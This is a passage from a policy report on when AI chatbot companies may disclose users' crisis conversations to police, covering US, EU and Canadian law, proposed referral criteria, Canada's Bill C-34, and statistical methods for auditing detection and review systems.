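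The Supreme Court weakened the third-party doctrine on 29 June in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held 6 to 3 that police conduct a search when they get someone's phone location records from Google, even if the records cover only about two hours. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the majority compared these records to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. A conversation with an AI assistant about suicide seems at least as private as a calendar stored there.

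The government could argue that a chatbot company does more than store a document, because its model reads the message and replies. American courts have long held that someone who confides in another person takes the risk that the listener will tell the police. The outcome may depend on whether a court considers a chatbot more like a notebook or a listener.

*Chatrie* also left open how broad a warrant may be. Police usually name a suspect, but with a reverse warrant they ask a company to identify everyone who did a certain thing. In September 2025 federal investigators obtained a warrant for ChatGPT data to identify a suspect who had described his prompts to an undercover agent. One prompt, about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, probably matched only one person. A warrant for everyone who had written about killing a manager would match thousands, including many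 who were only venting. Pfefferkorn notes that reverse warrants for location grew to make up more than a quarter of the American warrants Google received, until Google changed its storage and could no longer comply.

In an emergency, the police can ask a company for a user's data without a warrant. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires them to explain the danger, why they have no time to get a warrant and how the data would help. The company then decides whether to comply. Bloomberg reported that in 2021 hackers used forged police emergency requests to get customers' addresses and phone numbers from Apple and Meta. A violent partner with a contact in the police could try something similar, so a company should call the police force back on a number it finds independently.

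For users in the EU, OpenAI's policy requires an order under Irish law, and police from other countries normally have to go through official channels between governments. A newer EU regulation may shorten that route. Since August 2026, it has let authorities in one member state order some online services based in another to produce data, within eight hours in an emergency. As with Article 18, it isn't clear whether the regulation covers chatbots.

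### Is there a privilege for conversations with AI?

Legal privilege keeps certain conversations out of court, such as those with a lawyer or, in American federal courts, a psychotherapist, but it doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot. In a New York fraud case, *United States v. Heppner*, a judge let prosecutors see what the defendant had asked Claude about his possible defences. TechSpot's *ChatGPT conversations could end up in court* explains that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to consult it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that another ruling favours the user on a narrower question, whether people lose protection for their own legal preparation by using AI to write it.

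The best argument for an AI privilege is that a person can tell a therapist and a chatbot the same thing for the same reason, yet courts protect only the conversation with the therapist. But therapists are trained and licensed, and can lose their license for abusing a patient's trust. A broad privilege could also keep courts from seeing evidence that a chatbot encouraged a suicide or helped plan a shooting. If legislators create a privilege, it should belong to the user or their family, so that the company can't use it to defend itself. It also shouldn't restrict emergency disclosures.

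Christakis points out that the other side in a divorce or employment dispute can demand a person's chats. In case C, the partner's lawyer might ask for everything she wrote about him. If the Stored Communications Act applies, OpenAI generally can't give him the contents of her chats in response to a civil subpoena, so he would have to demand them from her. Her lawyer could then ask the judge to withhold the address.

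Christakis argues that the features that make chatbots useful, such as memory and long histories, also create records that police, litigants and thieves could obtain. He therefore favours technical protection alongside legal rules. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes users' conversations with its AI inside sealed hardware, so Meta can't read them. A warrant served on Meta would obtain little from such a chat, but Meta's staff also couldn't read it to send help.

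### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and anyone acting as its agent, but not a private company acting for its own reasons. If OpenAI scans chats to keep its service safe and tells the police what it finds, the scan generally needs no warrant. A law requiring the scan could change that. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required some of the tests and encouraged others.

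If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for threats and the software flagged the user in case B, his lawyer could argue that the government had searched hundreds of millions of people's private messages without a warrant or any reason to suspect them. If the judge agreed, the judge might exclude the conversation from evidence. Courts sometimes admit such evidence when the police relied on a statute in good faith, so prosecutors in an early case might still be able to use the conversation. Prosecutors in later cases might not, and the scanning law could then help a killer avoid prison.

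The child abuse statute avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Courts have mostly accepted that providers who scan under that law act as private businesses. A duty to report threats could follow the same model.

The line between private and government searches also affects what a referral should contain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts disagree. A company that wants its referral to withstand a legal challenge should have a person review everything before sending it.

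### The three cases in three places

The table assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots and uses Canada's current law. In case C, the detail is the new address.

| Question | Place | Case A: suicide risk | Case B: threat to Daniel | Case C: hiding from a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the company tell someone unasked? | US | Public emergency services; the sister only with the user's consent | Police, but probably not Daniel directly | Police in an emergency; a refuge only with her consent |
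| | EU | Usually only with explicit consent, until the user can't give it | Yes, to protect Daniel's life | With her consent, or to protect her life |
| | Canada | Anyone who needs to know in an emergency, with written notice to the user | Police or Daniel | As in case A, but the notice could reach the partner |
| Must it? | US | No | No general federal duty; state law is unsettled | Not for an adult |
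| | EU | Generally no | Yes, if the chatbot is a hosting service | Possibly, if staff learn of the assaults |
| | Canada | Not for an adult | No general duty | Not for an adult |
| May it keep the detail? | US | Mostly yes; Washington requires consent beyond what the service needs | Yes | Yes, subject to its own promises and state law |
| | EU | Usually only with explicit consent | While a real risk or legal claim remains | Only while a stated purpose requires it |
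| | Canada | With consent, and only while needed | While needed to deal with the threat | With consent, and only while needed |
| Can the state obtain it? | US | With a warrant, or on request in an emergency | The same | The same; the partner can't normally get it from the company |
| | EU | With an order, usually through Ireland, or on request in an emergency | The same | The same |
| | Canada | Usually through American legal process; in an emergency, through an American agency | The same | The same |

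## Writing a policy that can be checked, and auditing it

American and Canadian law mostly allows an AI company to report a threat but doesn't require it to, so the company's own rules determine what happens to most crisis disclosures. Rules that rely on words such as "credible" are hard to check because a company can justify almost any decision under them. A checkable rule would lead two people who read the same conversation independently to the same decision. It would also require the company to keep enough records for someone else to tell whether it followed the rule.

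### Eight criteria for telling the police

Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when a company is justified in telling the police about a private conversation without being asked. Each criterion is required, presumptive or recommended. A company can't justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It can justify one that fails a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it published beforehand. Failing a recommended criterion doesn't rule out a referral, but it leaves the user with less protection.

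The last column shows what the researchers found when they checked the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI against the criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Strength | What the six companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of death or serious physical harm? | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such risks |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent risks |
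| 3. Target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive | No company requires this |
| 4. Judgment | Does a person decide, from facts in the conversation, using published factors? | Required | Only OpenAI commits to a human decision; none lists the deciding facts |
| 5. Recipient | Do the police hear only about risks to others? | Recommended | Only OpenAI excludes self-harm |
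| 6. Minimisation | Does the company name the types of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required | Only Microsoft limits the amount, to "limited information" |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure, and tell the user after a referral? | Publishing is required; telling the user is recommended | Only OpenAI publishes both criteria and procedure; none promises to tell the user |

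The strengths come partly from three American rules that let somebody break a confidence to prevent harm: HIPAA's rule on serious threats, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three apply only when the harm is serious and the decision has an honest or factual basis, so Cheon and colleagues made both conditions required. They made an identifiable victim presumptive because only California's rules include that condition.

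Two of the choices depart from this pattern. All three rules require imminence in some form, but the researchers made it only a presumptive requirement, because a strict one would miss a user who has bought a gun for an attack and hasn't chosen a date. The researchers also require human review and published deciding factors, which none of the rules do, because a mistaken referral can end in an arrest that is hard to undo. Both choices are sensible, but they are the researchers' own, and a company could reject them without contradicting the law.

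The exception for missing dates and targets applies only if a reviewer finds concrete means and preparations in the conversation and confirms both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. In practice, this is close to requiring credible signs of preparation but no date.

Criterion 7 is aimed at legislatures. American law generally stops prosecutors from using a patient's addiction treatment records against them without consent or a court order. Cheon and colleagues suggest a similar rule requiring a judge to review a referred conversation before anyone could use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it under the usual rules as evidence of another crime. The rule would protect defendants like the Florida woman charged over what she typed to Claude.

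### Narrow notices and broad privacy policies

The main finding from the 27 documents, which include privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices, is that documents from the same company often set different limits. OpenAI's safety notice mentions only imminent and credible risks to other people. Its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, also lets the company share data with governments to protect its own rights or property. Anthropic's consumer terms reserve a right to report users to the police "at our sole discretion" and don't limit what information the company may send.

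Users and auditors therefore can't tell which limit applies. Each company could easily fix this by adding a sentence to its privacy policy stating that the safety notice governs any referral the company makes on its own initiative.

Five of the six companies promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta also promise to notify users after an emergency has passed. None of the five extends its promise to referrals it makes on its own initiative, although delayed notice would work there too.

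### What a reading of documents can miss

OpenAI's good results on severity and imminence depend on which of its documents takes precedence. The three evaluators first treated the broad privacy provisions as defining what a company had reserved the right to do. They then decided that the more specific document takes precedence, and rejudged seven of their 48 items. Under the earlier reading, no company limits its referrals to serious or imminent risks. Cheon and colleagues report both readings, but OpenAI has never stated which of its documents takes precedence.

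The evaluators all agreed on 41 of the 48 items, or 85%, and settled the rest by majority. The 85% overstates how consistently they applied some of the criteria. On severity, minimisation and advance notice, they agreed on only 11 of 18 items, or 61%. They agreed on every item for the other five criteria, but one of these was telling the user after a referral, and the documents contained nothing on that to disagree about. The evaluators also co-wrote the study and worked from shared guidelines, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

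A bigger limit is that a company may do more or less than its documents promise. Anthropic apparently has people review threats before it reports them, though it hasn't committed to this in its documents. Another company could publish a perfect policy without changing its reviewers' instructions. Someone therefore has to test whether a company keeps its promises, which requires the promises to be precise.

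### An illustrative rule

The table below is an illustration, not any company's policy. It specifies eight things that a rule must define before anyone can check it. Another drafter could reasonably choose different deadlines, but a rule without deadlines would be much harder to audit.

| | Threat to someone else | Risk of suicide | User hiding from someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software flags a threat to life | Software flags talk of suicide | The user mentions hiding from someone |
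| Evidence needed | Real intent to kill or seriously injure, plus a weapon, other preparation, or a named target and a time within 24 hours | For an alert, a serious concern. For an ambulance, an attempt under way and a usable location | The user's word |
| Who decides | Two reviewers, or one if the attack may be hours away | One reviewer with clinical training | The user, or a reviewer if the user's life is in immediate danger |
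| What is sent, and to whom | To police: the threat, both sides of the exchange, any sign of fiction, and a list of unverified details | To the chosen contact: that suicide came up, when, and how urgent it seems. To an ambulance service: the location and the danger | Nothing, unless the user asks, the law requires it or the user's life is in immediate danger |
| Time limit | Review within an hour. Police hear within 15 minutes of an urgent decision, or within 24 hours otherwise | Review within an hour, or within five minutes if an attempt is under way | The address never enters memory, and the company masks it in the log and chat history within 24 hours |
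| Retention | Dismissed flags, 30 days. Bans and referrals, until the appeal period ends | Dismissed flags, 30 days. Alerts and calls, until the appeal period ends | No copy of the address after masking |
| Notice | Within 90 days, unless police confirm in writing that it would endanger someone or harm an investigation | Before an alert. After an ambulance call, when the user next logs in | On screen only, never by email |
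| Appeal | Within 60 days of notice, to a reviewer who took no part in the decision | The same | At any time, through a form that sends no email |

In the first column, the company would normally keep a referred conversation for up to 150 days. That is less than the eight months between the Tumbler Ridge ban and the killings, so staff need to be able to extend the limit for a fixed time if they record the reason. A disagreement among reviewers about whether to call the police should always count as a reason to extend it.

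### Cases A, B and C under the rule

In case B, the user writes, "I'm going to shoot Daniel when he locks up tonight." The message names a target and a time within 24 hours, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the intent is real. If the rest of the chat is about the second act of a script, the reviewer records "fiction" and the company deletes the flagged copy after 30 days. If the user has spent weeks complaining about Daniel and has asked where to buy ammunition, one reviewer calls the police within 15 minutes and asks them to warn him.

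The rule works less well for the office worker. Suppose Daniel moves a deadline on Thursday and a colleague types, "I'm going to kill Daniel tomorrow morning." That message also includes a named target and a time within 24 hours, so only the reviewer's judgment that it isn't sincere prevents a report to the police. No wording can remove the need for that judgment, but the company can make it more consistent by publishing invented examples, each with the decision and the reasons for it.

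Cheon and colleagues offer four such examples. Their criteria rule out a referral for fiction or venting, call for one when a user has a knife and means to hurt a particular person tonight, and permit one when a user has bought a gun for an attack but set no date. In the fourth example, a user plans to kill their family and then themselves. The company would tell the police only about the risk to the family and route the suicide risk to crisis support. But the officers who respond will face both dangers at once. They should know that the person may want to die, because it changes how they ought to approach.

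In case A, the user writes about suicide at 11.40 at night and gives the address in Mill Lane. There is no attempt under way, so no ambulance is sent. If the user has nominated their sister, she is told by about 12.40. If they write at 12.05 that they have swallowed the pills, a reviewer has five minutes to read the message and call an ambulance. A company that doesn't have the staff to meet that deadline at night should say so in its policy, so that users don't wait for help that isn't coming.

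In case C, the company sends nothing and masks the new address. A partner who scrolls up will see a gap where the address was and know that she gave one. Deleting the whole message would hide that, but she might lose her own record of what he did. Masking probably does less harm. If she writes that he is breaking down the door, a reviewer sends the police her address, because they can't reach her without it.

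### Canada's Bill C-34

Companies don't have to write their rules in this much detail, although legislators have begun to require parts of them. Canada's proposed *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) goes furthest. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and put duties on large chatbot services that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. These services probably include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

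Section 51 requires the service to "immediately interrupt its interaction" if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The service must then direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is open at that moment and lets the user deal with a human being. Cases A and B would trigger the duty, but case C would not. Requiring that somebody be available is an improvement on a list of phone numbers. But the section doesn't specify how long the interruption lasts, and a long one could make the user in case A feel hung up on.

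Section 58 would require each company to submit a digital safety plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding when to notify the police that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person. The words "if any" mean that a company would have to disclose such criteria only if it has them. A company that has notified any police force would also have to give the number of notifications, the name of each force and the circumstances. Under section 17, the Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, what they should send and how.

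The public would see less than the Commission would. The published plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could prejudice a criminal investigation. A company may also leave out technical or commercial information that it consistently treats as confidential. OpenAI might argue that this exception covers its investigators' unpublished criteria, in which case readers would learn how many notifications it made but not how it decided to make them.

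The plan also wouldn't have to include how many conversations reviewers read and dismissed, or how many notifications turned out to be mistaken, though regulations could require both. The bill lets the Commission give accredited research organisations access to some company data, but not to the conversations or the circumstances of police notifications. Researchers therefore couldn't check individual decisions, but the Commission's inspectors could, because they may demand any document or information they consider necessary. A company that broke the law would face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater.

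Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, criticizes both sections in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. He argues that section 51 forces companies to monitor everything, and that vague duties backed by large penalties will push them to report doubtful cases to the police. Under section 12 of the bill, companies needn't search proactively for harmful content. That doesn't fully answer his objection, because a service can't interrupt a suicidal user without detecting what the user wrote. But the model could detect it without showing the chat to anyone.

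Neilson is partly right about the police. He suggests that the crisis service in section 51 could be the police, but the section directs the user to a service and doesn't send the conversation anywhere. The penalties also don't apply directly to a company that ignores the police guidelines, since the guidelines aren't binding. Still, a company that published a low number of notifications would look terrible after a massacre, and nothing in section 58 would make it look bad for notifying too often. Publishing the number of mistaken notifications would balance the pressure to notify.

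Cheon and colleagues cite *Balancing safety and privacy*, a commentary by de Mello Barreto (2025) that proposes safeguards for any legal duty to monitor and report the misuse of AI. The safeguards include data minimisation, purpose limitation, legal process and independent oversight. Of these, the chatbot sections do best on oversight. They keep personal information out of safety plans, but they leave the contents of a police report to guidelines, don't limit how the police use it and don't involve a judge before it is made. The oversight is also disputed. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes testimony in which OpenMedia, a digital rights group, urged members of parliament to make the Commission more independent.

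The bill is not yet law. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the committee studying it had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. It quotes a Conservative member who said that, by the government's own estimates, the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. Even if the bill passes early in 2027, the police guidelines may not appear until 2028.

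### California and New York

Two American states have laws on companion chatbots, but neither law covers threats to other people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from running such a chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many of these crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include personal information, and the state will post the data online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

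The count of notices will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that a company's detector works well or that it flags many users who are not at risk. An earlier draft of the law would have required more informative reports. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243*, an analysis of that draft, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. They would also have had to submit to regular audits by an independent third party. The enacted law requires none of these.

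New York's law is shorter. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) requires an AI companion to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to crisis services. The next section, in force since 5 November 2025, also requires that users be told they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours. Neither section requires a company to publish or report anything. A related proposal, *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (LegiPlex, 2025), would also have covered physical harm to others.

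| | Canada, Bill C-34 (proposed) | California, SB 243 | New York, sections 1701 and 1702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers threats to others | Yes | No | No |
| What must happen in the chat | An interruption, and directions to a human who is available | A notice pointing to crisis services | A notice pointing to crisis services |
| What the company must count | Police notifications, by force | Notices to users | Nothing |
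| Who can check | Government inspectors | Injured people, through the courts | – |

Another California bill would have made human decisions easier to audit. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) described it in April, a user's first credible statement about harming themselves or others would trigger a warning. A second within 72 hours would pause the chatbot until a human moderator had read the statement in context, chosen a course of action and documented the reasons. Auditors need those written reasons, but the pause is risky because someone who mentioned suicide on Monday and again on Wednesday night would lose the conversation until a moderator was free.

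### Five ways to test the system

None of these laws shows whether the system works on a given night. An auditor would have to test each part of it.

**Scripted test users** test the finished product as a customer would use it. The auditor opens accounts under invented names, lets some accounts age for months, and follows a script based on case A, B or C in each. The auditor then checks whether the model repeats the address, whether the warning appears and how long the alert takes. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents in much this way. Scripts for case B need a safeguard, because a convincing fake threat could send armed police to somebody's home. One person outside the review team should hold a sealed list of test accounts and stop any referral about them at the last step.

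**Seeded cases** are invented conversations that the auditor feeds to the detector in bulk, counting how many it flags. If it flags 270 of 300 threats, its sensitivity is 90%, give or take about three percentage points. The set should also include harmless conversations that look dangerous, such as a crime novelist working out a plot or a parent describing intrusive thoughts. The detector will probably do better on invented conversations than on real ones.

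**Blind re-review** tests the human reviewers' decisions. New reviewers read a sample of old cases, including dismissed flags, without knowing what the first reviewers decided or what the user did later. The outcome must be hidden because a reviewer who knows that a user later killed people is likely to read warnings into the earlier messages. If the company deletes dismissed flags after 30 days, the auditor has to draw a sample every month.

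Simple agreement between reviewers can mislead here. Suppose each reviewer refers 2% of cases, chosen at random. They will still agree about 96% of the time, because both dismiss nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the reviewers agreed on 97% of these cases, kappa would be only about 0.23. The sample should therefore contain many borderline cases, where disagreement would show.

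**Deletion checks** use a planted detail, such as an invented street name that appears nowhere else. The auditor types it into a chat, deletes the chat and the memory, and waits until the company's deletion deadline has passed. Asking the assistant for the street name, as Jarin and colleagues did with their invented users, tests only what the assistant can recall. The auditor has to search the company's storage, including backups, safety notes and its contractors' systems, to find out whether the street name is still there.

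**Outcome tracking** means asking the police what they found. A short form would be enough, covering whether they reached the right person, whether there was a weapon, whether they judged the threat real, and whether anyone was hurt or charged. The company needs only the totals, not the names. Police forces that stopped an attack may be more willing to reply than those that frightened someone harmless, so the auditor should publish the response rate too. Even complete answers won't show how many attacks the referrals prevented.

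### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor runs 300 scripted tests and the system passes them all. If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 passes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. When every test passes, dividing three by the number of tests gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

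This result is weaker than it sounds because 1% of the 1.2 million people a week who may show signs of suicidal planning is 12,000 people. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to roughly 1.6%.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor runs ten scripts 30 times each, and the system treats a given script the same way every time, the 300 runs give no more information than ten, and the upper limit is about 26%. It is much better to write 300 different conversations that vary the user's age, dialect and way of hinting at danger.

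### Threats that the software missed

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare threats in unflagged conversations. If one unflagged conversation in a million contains a real threat, an auditor who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of finding any. Finding none would show only that the rate is below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate.

The auditor would have to read about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one threat. At five minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. On average, they would find three threats and read the private conversations of nearly three million harmless people.

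It makes more sense to look where misses are likely. Suppose that one in 10,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the detector's threshold, and that this group contains half of the missed threats. One in 200 conversations in the group would then contain a real threat, so reading 600 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The group may contain less than half of the missed threats, because the user who asks only when a shop closes could score close to zero. A slower and more capable model could search for such cases by rereading a large sample of low-scoring conversations together with each user's earlier ones.

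A company will discover some misses only after an attack. Once the police name an attacker, the company can check whether that person had an account, which is how OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account. A company should do this after every mass killing and tell its regulator the result, even if it finds nothing.

### Protecting the conversations from the auditors

Auditing real conversations exposes what people disclosed in a crisis to more strangers, so audits should use invented users wherever they are sufficient. Scripted tests, seeded cases and most deletion checks don't need real conversations. For checks that do, the auditor can run software inside the company's systems and send out only totals.

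Blind re-review requires somebody to read real conversations. Auditors should read them on the company's machines, with names and addresses hidden, and should be unable to copy anything. They could open each conversation in steps, as the first reviewers should, with the system recording each step. Other details can still identify a person, such as being the only vet on an island, so an auditor who recognises somebody should stop reading and hand the case to a colleague.

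Auditors also need to know that nobody has altered the records before the audit. For each company document they had saved, Cheon and colleagues published a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A company could send its regulator a fingerprint of each referral decision on the day it makes the decision. The regulator would learn nothing about the user, but an auditor could later confirm that the reasons in the file were the original ones.

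Published totals can identify people as well. Section 58 of Bill C-34 calls for the number of police notifications and the name of each force. In a town with a small police force, a count of one might let neighbours work out whom the police visited. The published plan should group small forces, and the Commission can keep the exact figures.
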